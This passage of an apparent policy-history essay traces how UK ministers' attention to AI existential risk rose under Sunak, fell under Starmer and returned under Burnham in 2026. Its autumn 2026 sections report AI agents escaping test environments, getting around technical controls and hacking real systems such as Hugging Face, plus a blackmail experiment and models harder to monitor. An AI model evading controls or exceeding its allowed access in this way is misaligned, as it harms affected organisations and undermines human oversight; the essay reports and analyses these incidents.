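- develop their own policies to deal with those risks, which could differ from country to country
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
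- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The signatories also encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration had no budget, no enforcement body and no deadline except the next meeting. It did not require Britain to change its white paper, and the signatories agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, the white paper's own phrase.

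A week later, Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had helped to organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was a communiqué that created no formal obligations (*Oral evidence*, 2023). It was therefore more a shared position than a commitment, although openly renouncing it would have done a government some diplomatic harm.

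A separate agreement on testing was more specific. China's government was not among those named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Clifford said that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release, but that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The summit also produced plans for an international scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two more summits, in South Korea and France. Clifford told the committee that both hosts had accepted on the basis that these would be safety summits, but that the hosts could choose the subject, which became important in Paris.

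### Who brought the issue to No 10

Many people have some claim to have persuaded Sunak, but the roles of his advisers are the best documented. Clifford was advising on the taskforce by April, ran much of the diplomacy before the summit, and explained his reasoning to Parliament. Henry de Zoete, who wrote to Burnham in 2026 as a director of AISI, was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Henry de Zoete*, he led the government's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI.

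It is less clear what either man changed. Clifford was already advising on the taskforce when its purpose was mostly economic, so his arrival alone cannot explain the turn to safety. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in government, gives de Zoete a larger role. In Dunn's account, after arriving in Downing Street in 2022, de Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. Dunn interviewed Case on the record but does not identify a source for this story or give an exact date.

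The government's statement of 24 May shows that company heads had access to Sunak. Dunn adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's voice in early 2023. The demonstration could easily have impressed him, but a fake voice is evidence about fraud and disinformation and has little to do with extinction. The companies also wanted different things. One former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the government's focus on safety was putting people off AI.

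Researchers' involvement is easier to trace in documents than in meetings. The white paper cited work by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, as CSER pointed out, but a citation does not show that the work influenced the policy. Dunn, relying on an unnamed person who was present, describes a meeting at which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned the minister Alex Burghart that a superintelligent system could persuade people to do almost anything. Dunn says only that the meeting took place shortly after ChatGPT's launch. It may have been later, because Hinton did not begin his public warnings until he left Google in May 2023.

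In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through its parliament, thought Sunak only began to warn about AI in earnest after the letter. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that until then everyone in Britain was "asleep at the wheel". The dates fit his account, but he was an outsider with a rival approach to promote, and ministers published their relaxed white paper at about the same time as the letter.

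Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk partly to avoid duplicating the work of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, which was writing a code of conduct for AI companies. That explains why Britain focused its summit on this risk rather than another. Sunak could have seen that no other government had taken the lead on the subject and still have sincerely believed the warnings.

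Most of these accounts come from people with an interest in how the story is told. Clifford later took a senior job at Anthropic (openDemocracy, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*), and Sunak now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft. Clifford's evidence from November 2023 predates these roles and is probably the most useful explanation. He told the committee that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would release models in 2024 that had 10 to 100 times as much invested in them. He said nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do, and that the government wanted to act in "the calm before the storm".

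### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch was sudden and millions of people could try the product, so it was, loosely, a focusing event. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes its arrival as "galvanising" concerns that light-touch regulation might be insufficient.

But the events that Birkland studied were all disasters, and ChatGPT had caused no deaths or destruction when Sunak took up existential risk. It attracted attention as a useful product, and much of the government's early response, including the taskforce, was about making money from the technology. If the definition of a focusing event didn't require harm, it would also include the launch of the iPhone.

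The delay also counts against treating ChatGPT as a focusing event, because such events should have their effect within days or weeks. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, ministers still thought rules for such models were premature, and it took almost six months for a No 10 statement to mention existential threats. An oil spill is itself the damage people want to prevent, but to see ChatGPT as a warning about extinction, a minister had to accept an argument about what later systems might do, and someone had to make that argument. ChatGPT is therefore better seen as strong new evidence about the speed of progress, which made already worried experts more credible.

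The idea of a policy window fits better. By spring 2023, respected people had begun to describe the problem in public, the prime minister had spent time in Silicon Valley and wanted an international role for Britain, and a taskforce already had money. Clifford and de Zoete look like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, though much of the evidence for this comes from them or their colleagues.

The proposal is the weak point, because Kingdon thought that specialists worked out solutions well before a policy window opened, and the British government had worked out only half of one. TIME describes officials trying to work out what "early or priority access" to models meant after Sunak had announced it. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its developer's most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials then found that they could do the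 tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also needed assurances that the companies would not watch the tests, and settled for an agreement that the companies would not log them.

Friction also explains why some parts of the government moved in weeks and others hardly moved. The white paper had grown out of a 2022 policy paper that drew comments from more than 130 organisations and individuals, and ministers then gave the public 12 weeks to respond to it. By the time the consultation closed on 21 June 2023, Sunak had met the company heads, announced the summit and appointed Hogarth to lead a taskforce with a new focus. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, remarked in its reply to the consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, how much had happened in AI since March. Sunak could change what he said, whom he met and what a small team worked on without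 asking Parliament. Legislation needed far more agreement, and in October he was still saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

Friction also helps explain why the change came so late. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces British concern about catastrophic risk back to about 2012. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who worked in No 10, told Dunn that he met a group of MPs in 2021 to warn them that AI models could carry someone else's political views. They asked him, "What's AI?" Jones and Baumgartner would call the MPs' unfamiliarity with AI a cognitive cost. ChatGPT had removed much of that cost by 2023, because people in Westminster now knew what AI was.

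None of this shows why Sunak moved in May rather than in February or September. Clifford's account suggests that Sunak was responding sensibly to fast-moving evidence. That evidence was strong, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, less than four months after ChatGPT. But a government that simply followed the evidence would have made several small adjustments, and the April press release was perhaps one of them. The statement of 24 May looks more like a sudden change, and it happened at a meeting where Sunak could question the people building the systems.

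The public seems to have had little influence on the rise and fall in government attention. After the summit, Gill judged it in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* to be a success for the prime minister that voters were unlikely to notice. This made it easy for Sunak to take up the issue, since few voters objected, and for his successor to drop it.

### From a danger to a solution

Sunak's government continued to work on AI existential risk until it left office, but with less energy than in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes how that promise later contributed to company reports to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But in the weeks before Labour won the election on 4 July, politicians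 were arguing about taxes, hospitals and immigration.

De Zoete left No 10 that month. Clifford had gone back to the private sector after the Bletchley summit, but the new ministers wanted a different kind of advice from him. Before the end of July they asked him to write a plan for using AI to grow the economy, including how to get more AI into British offices and hospitals. This was consistent with what he had told a parliamentary committee earlier, when he spoke of the calm before the storm but also said that AI was "not a doom and gloom story".

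Dunn's description of a cabinet meeting in November 2024 is the clearest account of the change. Keir Starmer's ministers had been in office for about four months and were discovering how little money they had. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, introduced Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. This time Hassabis told ministers that AI could bring economic growth and a faster, more productive government by taking over administrative work. Starmer told them to be optimistic. Case, who attended as cabinet secretary, remembered "real enthusiasm" and said ministers thought AI was "the way out of this problem".

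A single on-the-record witness is stronger evidence than exists for most of the 2023 meetings, but he spoke well over a year later, to a journalist critical of the policy. Enthusiasts told ministers of savings large enough to impress any government short of money. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, estimated possible savings of £37 billion a year, and in 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". The cabinet did not discuss what such savings would involve, although Clifford had warned months earlier that the government could find out whether they existed only by "ripping up" and rebuilding parts of the state.

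Hassabis may not have changed his mind either. Before the Bletchley summit he had said that nobody should wait until the eve of AGI to discuss its risks, which is compatible with thinking that AI could shorten hospital waiting lists. But ministers had come to see AI differently. Sunak had treated it as a new problem that needed an international response, while Starmer's ministers saw it as a way to solve problems they already had.

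In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, new participants usually bring a new picture of an issue. In this case the politicians were new, but two of the most important people advising them, Clifford and Hassabis, were not. Kingdon's theory fits better, since he expected a policy window to close when new people took office. Friction theory also predicts that attention will fall when another issue becomes more pressing, as economic growth did in 2024. The case gives less support to Downs, who thought that people lose interest when they learn what a solution costs, because ministers had not yet asked anyone to bear much cost.

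Starmer published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. According to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*, Clifford then became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, with a team across No 10 and the science department. The plan called for far more computing power, special zones for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) notes that the plan treated AI as critical to the government's aims, "especially on growth", and encouraged British companies to challenge Silicon Valley. It describes Labour's early rhetoric on AI as "bullish and deferential".

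One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to keep supporting AISI and help it grow. But AISI was now one item in an economic programme, whereas Sunak had launched it in 2023 at a summit about the dangers of AI.

### Paris and the renaming of AISI

The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government widened the subject and called it the AI Action Summit, although Clifford believed France had agreed to hold a safety summit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, supported the final statement, which was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. Britain and the United States did not sign it.

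The British government said the statement did too little to clarify how countries would govern AI globally or to address hard questions of national security. Starmer's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons for not signing. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The UK's refusal to sign the Paris statement does not by itself show a retreat from Bletchley, because the statement contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. Some researchers who worried about existential risk disliked it for that reason, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. A government that was very worried about losing control of AI might also have refused to sign, but it would probably have asked in public for stronger language about the danger, as Sunak did in October 2023. Starmer's ministers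 made no comparable effort.

Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

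This last change was real. At Bletchley the institute's researchers had shown delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice to users whose messages suggested they were working class. AISI's new remit gave it much less reason to do such work. The effect on existential risk was more mixed. Dropping bias left the institute more time for the gravest dangers, but Kyle's examples were all of people misusing AI, not of a system escaping human control.

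### Three readings of the retreat

Ministers, at least, largely lost interest in existential risk. After July 2024, they spent most of the time they gave to AI on growth and public services. They did not introduce their promised bill on the most powerful models. In the June 2025 Spending Review, they mentioned AI in 38 places, by Dunn's count, and gave the Action Plan £2 billion.

That description is wrong for the government as a whole. In November 2024, the month Hassabis presented to the cabinet, the AI Security Institute (AISI), then still called the AI Safety Institute, was working with companies and academics on "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. It was also about to meet its counterparts from other countries, which by then numbered ten. The work continued after the renaming. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which is a question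 about loss of control. So far AISI's record supports Downs's point about institutions, though two or three years is a short test.

Perhaps only the vocabulary changed, and ministers still cared about the same risks under the name of security. Some evidence supports this, since national security had been part of the project from the start. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and Clifford had argued that government testing was needed because companies did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats. When Kyle announced the new name, Hogarth, who was still AISI's chair, said that security had always been its focus.

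The idea that only the wording changed fits AISI well but fits the cabinet less well. If ministers had only changed their wording, we would expect them to have kept warning about systems that people could not control, perhaps as a threat to national security, and to have brought forward the bill. Words can also affect what an institution does. A security body naturally looks for enemies, such as terrorists, criminals and hostile states, and may find it harder to account for a system that slips out of control without anyone intending it. AISI kept its research on control anyway, which suggests that its staff had a good deal of freedom to decide what the new name meant.

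The remaining explanation is that Britain was following the United States. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, the same day the American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after that. Later in February, the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers were delaying the AI bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. A Downing Street spokesperson told Dunn more generally that Britain needed a "stronger partnership" with the United States on AI.

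Britain also had practical reasons to stay close to the United States. AISI could not test the leading models without the cooperation of American companies. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a "very robust" partnership with the US government, built on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and notes that the institute had no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. If "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington, dropping it was an easy way to protect access to the models. No public document shows that ministers reasoned this way.

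The companies were also changing their message. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which is critical of the industry, describes how Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Whatever Trump did, ministers who listened to American executives would therefore have heard less about danger in 2025 than in 2023.

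The dates weaken the argument that American pressure explains the retreat as a whole. Labour commissioned the Action Plan in July 2024, when Biden was president and his administration was building its own AI safety institute. Starmer published the plan a week before Trump's inauguration. American pressure therefore cannot have caused the turn to growth, though the prospect of a second Trump presidency may have made it easier.

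The explanation is much stronger for February 2025. Within a week, the UK government made two decisions that pleased Washington, and reports of a delayed bill followed. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the UK was not simply copying the US when it renamed its institute, because the US did not remove "safety" from its own institute's name until June, almost four months after Kyle had done so in Munich.

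## How attention returned in autumn 2026

While ministers concentrated on growth, AISI went on testing frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above the trend. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. Burnham became prime minister in July, the same month that a group of AI agents escaped from a test and got into another company's computers.

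### The summer's incidents

An AI agent is a model that uses digital tools to work through a long task with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In questions to ministers, the Dutch senator Nicolaï (2026) cited two accounts of the incident, both dated 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents with agents that summer.

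On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the requirements for reporting such incidents were adequate. Burnham had already given Narayan a seat at Cabinet. Narayan worked in both the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

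Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He explained that in each case people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and that the agents had then done things nobody intended. They got around technical controls and reached real systems outside the test. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days.

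Narayan asked MPs to see the incidents in context. All of them happened in testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and AISI had given its own agents internet access on purpose. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after reaching the real internet. He thought existing good practice and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the incidents look like deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control.

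The incidents were still better evidence than ministers had had before. The blackmail experiment that the Lords Library described involved a fictional company, whereas these agents affected real organisations, including Hugging Face. Narayan noted that all of them had met the cyber security standards of their own countries. A sceptic could blame careless testing, but carelessness by the leading companies and the government's own testing body would also be a concern.

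Most of the action Narayan listed had begun before his statement, including money for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents with agents. His main warning, he wrote, was that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security.

### A resignation and its audience

On 9 September, two days after the statement, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. It also reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released, was harder to monitor for misaligned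 behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction and has an interest in such surges. But politicians elsewhere also reacted quickly. On 10 September the Dutch MP Stoffer sent his government questions that cited news reports of the resignation. The responsible state secretary, Aerdts, replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (2026). On 16 September a coalition of American campaign groups told the US Senate that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

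Coxon's resignation showed that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up his job. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but the resignation provided no new measurements and leaves open whether he was right. It also came too late to have caused the government's first response.

It could have affected what followed. On the same day as the American letter, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham later reminded MPs that in September, the month of Labour's annual conference, he had promised that Britain would put AI "at the very top of our agenda" for its G20 presidency. Byrne published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy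 Burnham* (2026).

Some of the pressure had other origins. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, appeared on 14 September after an inquiry mostly about discrimination, privacy and access to redress. The committee called for immediate action and observed that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although ministers had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. This suggests that the priorities of the Starmer years were still visible two months after Burnham took over.

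### Parliament opens an inquiry

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), given at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" in recent weeks, and that the government ought to take such warnings extremely seriously. That remark was about as close as a minister came that autumn to saying that people like Coxon had made a difference. He also said that the government would legislate wherever necessary, and that AISI would publish an initial view of where technical standards needed to improve.

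The same day, the House of Commons Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an introduction that gave MPs an easy way to learn about the debate. It explained that researchers still disagreed about what the risks were, how likely they were and how best to reduce them.

Byrne's committee took evidence the next day. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and senior officials. Byrne announced a long-term inquiry and described "disarray among the tech giants" over rules (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. On 23 October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor,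 2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. By then, calls for regulation were growing, and AISI had to respond to them cautiously.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November, four weeks after that hearing, and published it on 18 November. Byrne said the report contained many of the principles Burnham later adopted. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour, two were Conservative and two were Liberal Democrat.

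They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government had not defined which harms and risks were acceptable. Before a model's release, it had no legal right to access the model, no independent check on the company's safety claims, too few controls on how companies trained and used models internally, and no way to require evidence of safety. If something went wrong, companies did not have to report it, and ministers had no power to restrict or stop a model. Liability rules, whistleblower protections, and safeguards for models that developers could not withdraw after release were also too weak.

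The committee made recommendations on each gap and proposed five approaches that might have to work together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system had infringed
- criminal penalties for using models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

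The committee also wanted a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Much of its argument was economic. Citing OECD estimates, it said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, but argued that the country would not get this gain if people did not trust AI. Sunak's first plans for the taskforce had rested on a similar argument.

The committee wrote that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". In September, Narayan had discussed this only as a possibility.

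### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the last full week of November, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. DWP pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, so the attack concerned voters much more directly than an incident on a platform for AI developers.

Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers. The Prime Minister's Office was more careful, saying that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government.

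Even if investigators confirm AI's role, the attack is a stronger reason to improve the security of government computers than to accept Burnham's warning about control, because a criminal can break into a pension system using a model that follows instructions. Both concerns, however, grow as models get better at cyber tasks.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to the prime minister is dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon. De Zoete and Burnikell were much more certain of some of its main points than of others.

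| Subject | What AISI's directors told Burnham | How certain they were |
|---|---|---|
| AI building AI | Companies are using AI to build their next models | Stated as fact |
| Speed | This is accelerating development | They say there is evidence |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI might build more capable AI without any human involvement | "Highly uncertain" |
| Oversight | On the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm | They believe it, but "remain highly uncertain" |
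| Current safety methods | These have "significant limitations" | Stated as fact |
| Safety of future systems | No reliable evidence shows that current methods will be adequate for much more capable systems | A statement about missing evidence |

A lack of evidence that safety methods will work does not show that they will fail, but a similar lack of evidence would be enough for an engineer to refuse to approve a bridge.

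The passages that Burnham read out do not mention extinction or give a date or probability. They are more cautious than the committee's report of eleven days earlier, even though AISI knows more about the models. They go further than Narayan's statement in one respect: Narayan described what would follow if capabilities outran control, while de Zoete and Burnikell believed that this could happen on the current course.

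A Reuters report carried by the Straits Times said the letter claimed that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Those words were probably Burnham's rather than AISI's, because in Byrne's transcript he says them himself between the two quotations. AISI had called the prospect highly uncertain, while Burnham was describing how quickly it seemed to be approaching.

The letter is very unlikely to have been what first persuaded Burnham. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. On 30 November his office published a news release and the letter about ten minutes apart, and Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening. Governments do not usually prepare that much in a day. The letter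 more likely gave the public a record of advice that AISI had been giving him for some time.

### Burnham's own reasons

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and that his comments were not off the cuff. He said the intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and with other leaders. He also cited the rise in cyberattacks. He presented this as the start of a new conversation and said he did not want to alarm anyone.

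AISI is the strongest of these sources, since it tests the models itself and does not sell them. It has some interest in ministers thinking its subject matters, but if it were exaggerating for money or influence, it would probably have written a less hesitant letter.

By Burnham's account, the company heads told him that "intervention is needed" and that even they were becoming worried about how fast things were accelerating without guardrails. Little of this was new, since staff and leaders of frontier companies had signed an open letter earlier in 2026 asking for the means to slow development deliberately. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety among the signatories, and quotes Anthropic's announcement that its chief executive had signed. The private calls let Burnham ask questions, as Sunak had done in May 2023,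 but anyone who read the news already knew roughly what the company heads would say. MPs had also found the companies less open than this suggests. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company was using AI to keep AI safe.

Burnham's most striking statistic was that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers in that passage, so the rise could have been from two a month to thirteen, or from two hundred a month to well over a thousand.

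At a steady rate of growth, reports would have had to double about every month for Burnham's comparison to be true. For example, if monthly reports went from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, those six months would total 63, and the next month would bring 64. If reports had grown only as fast as AISI's measure of cyber tasks, which doubled every five months, November's total would have been about a quarter of the previous six months' total. Steady progress in the models therefore cannot explain the figure by itself. Attackers may have started using AI much more widely once it became good enough to be worth the effort.

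Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI and say so. By November they had been reading about dangerous AI for months, and the NCSC had published advice on AI agents in August. Because the figure is a count of reports, rising attention could have caused part of the increase that Burnham then cited as a reason to pay attention.

### Reasons that other people infer

Burnham acknowledged to MPs that he had begun to hear calls for a change in Britain's stance while preparing for the G20 presidency. He gave the danger from AI as his reason for intervening and presented the G20 as the occasion. A less generous reading is that he was about to chair the G20 and needed a subject, and AI was a good one. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees the presidency as a chance for Britain to lead on preventing loss of control, provided that the United States and China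 take part.

Britain's coming G20 presidency explains quite well why Burnham spoke when he did. He wanted to start the conversation before the Miami meeting, where Britain would take over. It does not explain why he chose AI, because a British government could have filled its year with debt, trade or climate change. It explains even less why he spoke about AI building itself when he could have promised the G20 an agreement on using AI in hospitals.

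A new prime minister also needs an agenda, preferably one different from his predecessor's. Burnham had put the AI minister in the Cabinet by 4 September, before Coxon's resignation and Narayan's statement, so some of his interest in AI came before the public alarm. He was not necessarily worried about extinction, because a Cabinet seat for AI would have made just as much sense for a government that mainly wanted growth. In October Narayan said the appointment showed that Britain took both the potential and the risks of AI seriously, but by then he had a strong reason to emphasise the risks.

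Public opinion may have pushed Burnham in the same direction. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he became prime minister. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, and it is harder to measure than worry. If a pollster asks whether AI might threaten humanity, many people who had not thought about it all week may agree. Asking people to name the country's most important issues, without giving them a list, is a better test of whether they would punish a prime minister for ignoring AI. Neither Narayan's September statement nor the No 10 release of 30 November cites either kind of poll. To show that voters moved Burnham, a pollster would need to have asked comparable samples the same question before July and after September, and to have found the change before he acted.

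The influence of campaigners and MPs is easier to trace. Byrne said Burnham's principles echoed his committee's report, and two of the four do match gaps the report identified, in incident reporting and independent checks. But the report came out only twelve days before Burnham spoke, and Byrne would naturally like to think it influenced him. The committee may have supplied some of the wording, and it certainly ensured that someone would ask the question. Pressure also came from more exclusive circles. Burnham mentioned that the King had been convening discussions on AI, with a session at the palace to follow earlier work at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts private policy conferences. A new view can spread quickly within the small governing elite that John and Jennings described.

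### Testing the explanations

AISI's measurements are the best evidence that ministers were responding to a fast-changing world. If the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete was 1 unit in December 2024 and kept doubling every five months, it reached about 14 units when Burnham took office in July 2026 and about 24 by November. About 44 per cent of the total rise would then have come in his first four months. A government whose attention rose at exactly the same rate would also have seemed to start paying attention suddenly in the autumn.

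The result depends on the scale, though. Counted in doublings, as AISI reported the trend, only 17 per cent of the rise came in those four months, so an attentive government would have increased its efforts steadily from early 2025. Ministers did the opposite for much of that year, at least in public. AISI's finding was also available in May, when the newest models were already above the trend. Fast-moving evidence explains why ministers had more to worry about in 2026 than in 2023, but not the delay over the summer.

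Dutch politicians had roughly the same evidence as British ones, but they had no G20 presidency and no Burnham. The evidence was enough to prompt questions in both Dutch chambers within weeks. In September 2026, Nicolaï asked whether the summer's incidents had changed the view of the Dutch intelligence and security services. According to Nicolaï, the services had judged in December 2024 that AI capable of taking control over people was not yet a threat to national security, and that the chance of it affecting national security was "very small". Aerdts, a state secretary (a junior minister), took forty-six days to answer Stoffer's questions. This suggests that the incidents account for much of the general rise in political attention, and that British circumstances help explain why it reached the prime minister in the UK.

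Focusing events do better here than they did in 2023, when ChatGPT had harmed nobody. The incident at Hugging Face was sudden, it became public, and it did some real damage. The main government actions can each be matched with something visible that came before:

| Government action | Event that may have prompted it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narayan's written statement, 7 September | OpenAI's account of the July incident, 26 August | 12 days |
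| Narayan's speech, 12 October | Coxon's resignation, 9 September | 33 days |
| Burnham's evidence, 30 November | Attack on DWP the week before | About a week |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was so much news about AI. Suppose eight alarming events had been spread evenly over the twelve weeks between Narayan's statement and Burnham's evidence. A minister who chose a date at random would still have had a two-in-three chance of acting in the week after one. The DWP attack is a particularly doubtful trigger because Burnham had made his G20 promise two months earlier, though the attack gave him an example and probably made his warning more urgent.

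The friction theory explains the part of the delay that the evidence doesn't. Before July, the information about cyber tasks existed and AISI could explain it, but ministers were busy with growth. A change of prime minister and a few incidents then produced a much larger response than either seemed to justify. The slowest parts of government also behaved as the theory predicts. Burnham could appoint a minister, telephone Amodei and make a promise within weeks. But a decision on legislation required agreement, and in October officials told Byrne's committee that ministers still hadn't reached it.

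But the government did make small adjustments before the jump, such as the NCSC's advice in August and the money that Narayan listed in September. One would expect these from officials who were following the evidence. Friction seems to have been high around the prime minister and Cabinet and lower among the specialists. The theory also cannot explain why the jump came under Burnham and not in May under Starmer, unless one adds the change of leader, a factor that belongs to Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

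On Kingdon's account, the window opened between July and September, when a visible problem coincided with a new prime minister. Proposals were also ready this time. In 2023 officials had to work out what early access to models meant after Sunak had announced it, but by November 2026 AISI had three years' experience of testing and MPs had a list of ten gaps. De Zoete, who had helped bring the subject to Sunak, also signed the letter to Burnham. The weakness of this account is that it would fit just as well if the new prime minister had taken up a different issue.

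Downs expected institutions to survive the loss of public interest. AISI survived and also produced the measurements in Narayan's statement and the advice in Burnham's evidence. Burnham credited Sunak with setting up AISI. A commitment from the first period of attention therefore helped to start the second. AISI had published worrying results for months before July without reviving attention, so it also needed a prime minister who wanted to hear them.

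## Ministers' statements and how the press reported them

Most people who heard about Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee saw a headline or a clip, and few read the transcript. Reporters have to shorten what ministers say, and qualifications are easy to cut, so someone who followed UK policy only through the news could misjudge how far the government's position had moved.

### What a statement can do

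Some statements report a belief. For example, Burnham said that the world was approaching a tipping point. He was describing a danger, which did not change anything in government, and he could have been wrong or exaggerating.

Ministers can also use statements to direct officials. On the same day, Burnham asked the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Because he made the request publicly, MPs and journalists can ask whether the review has finished.

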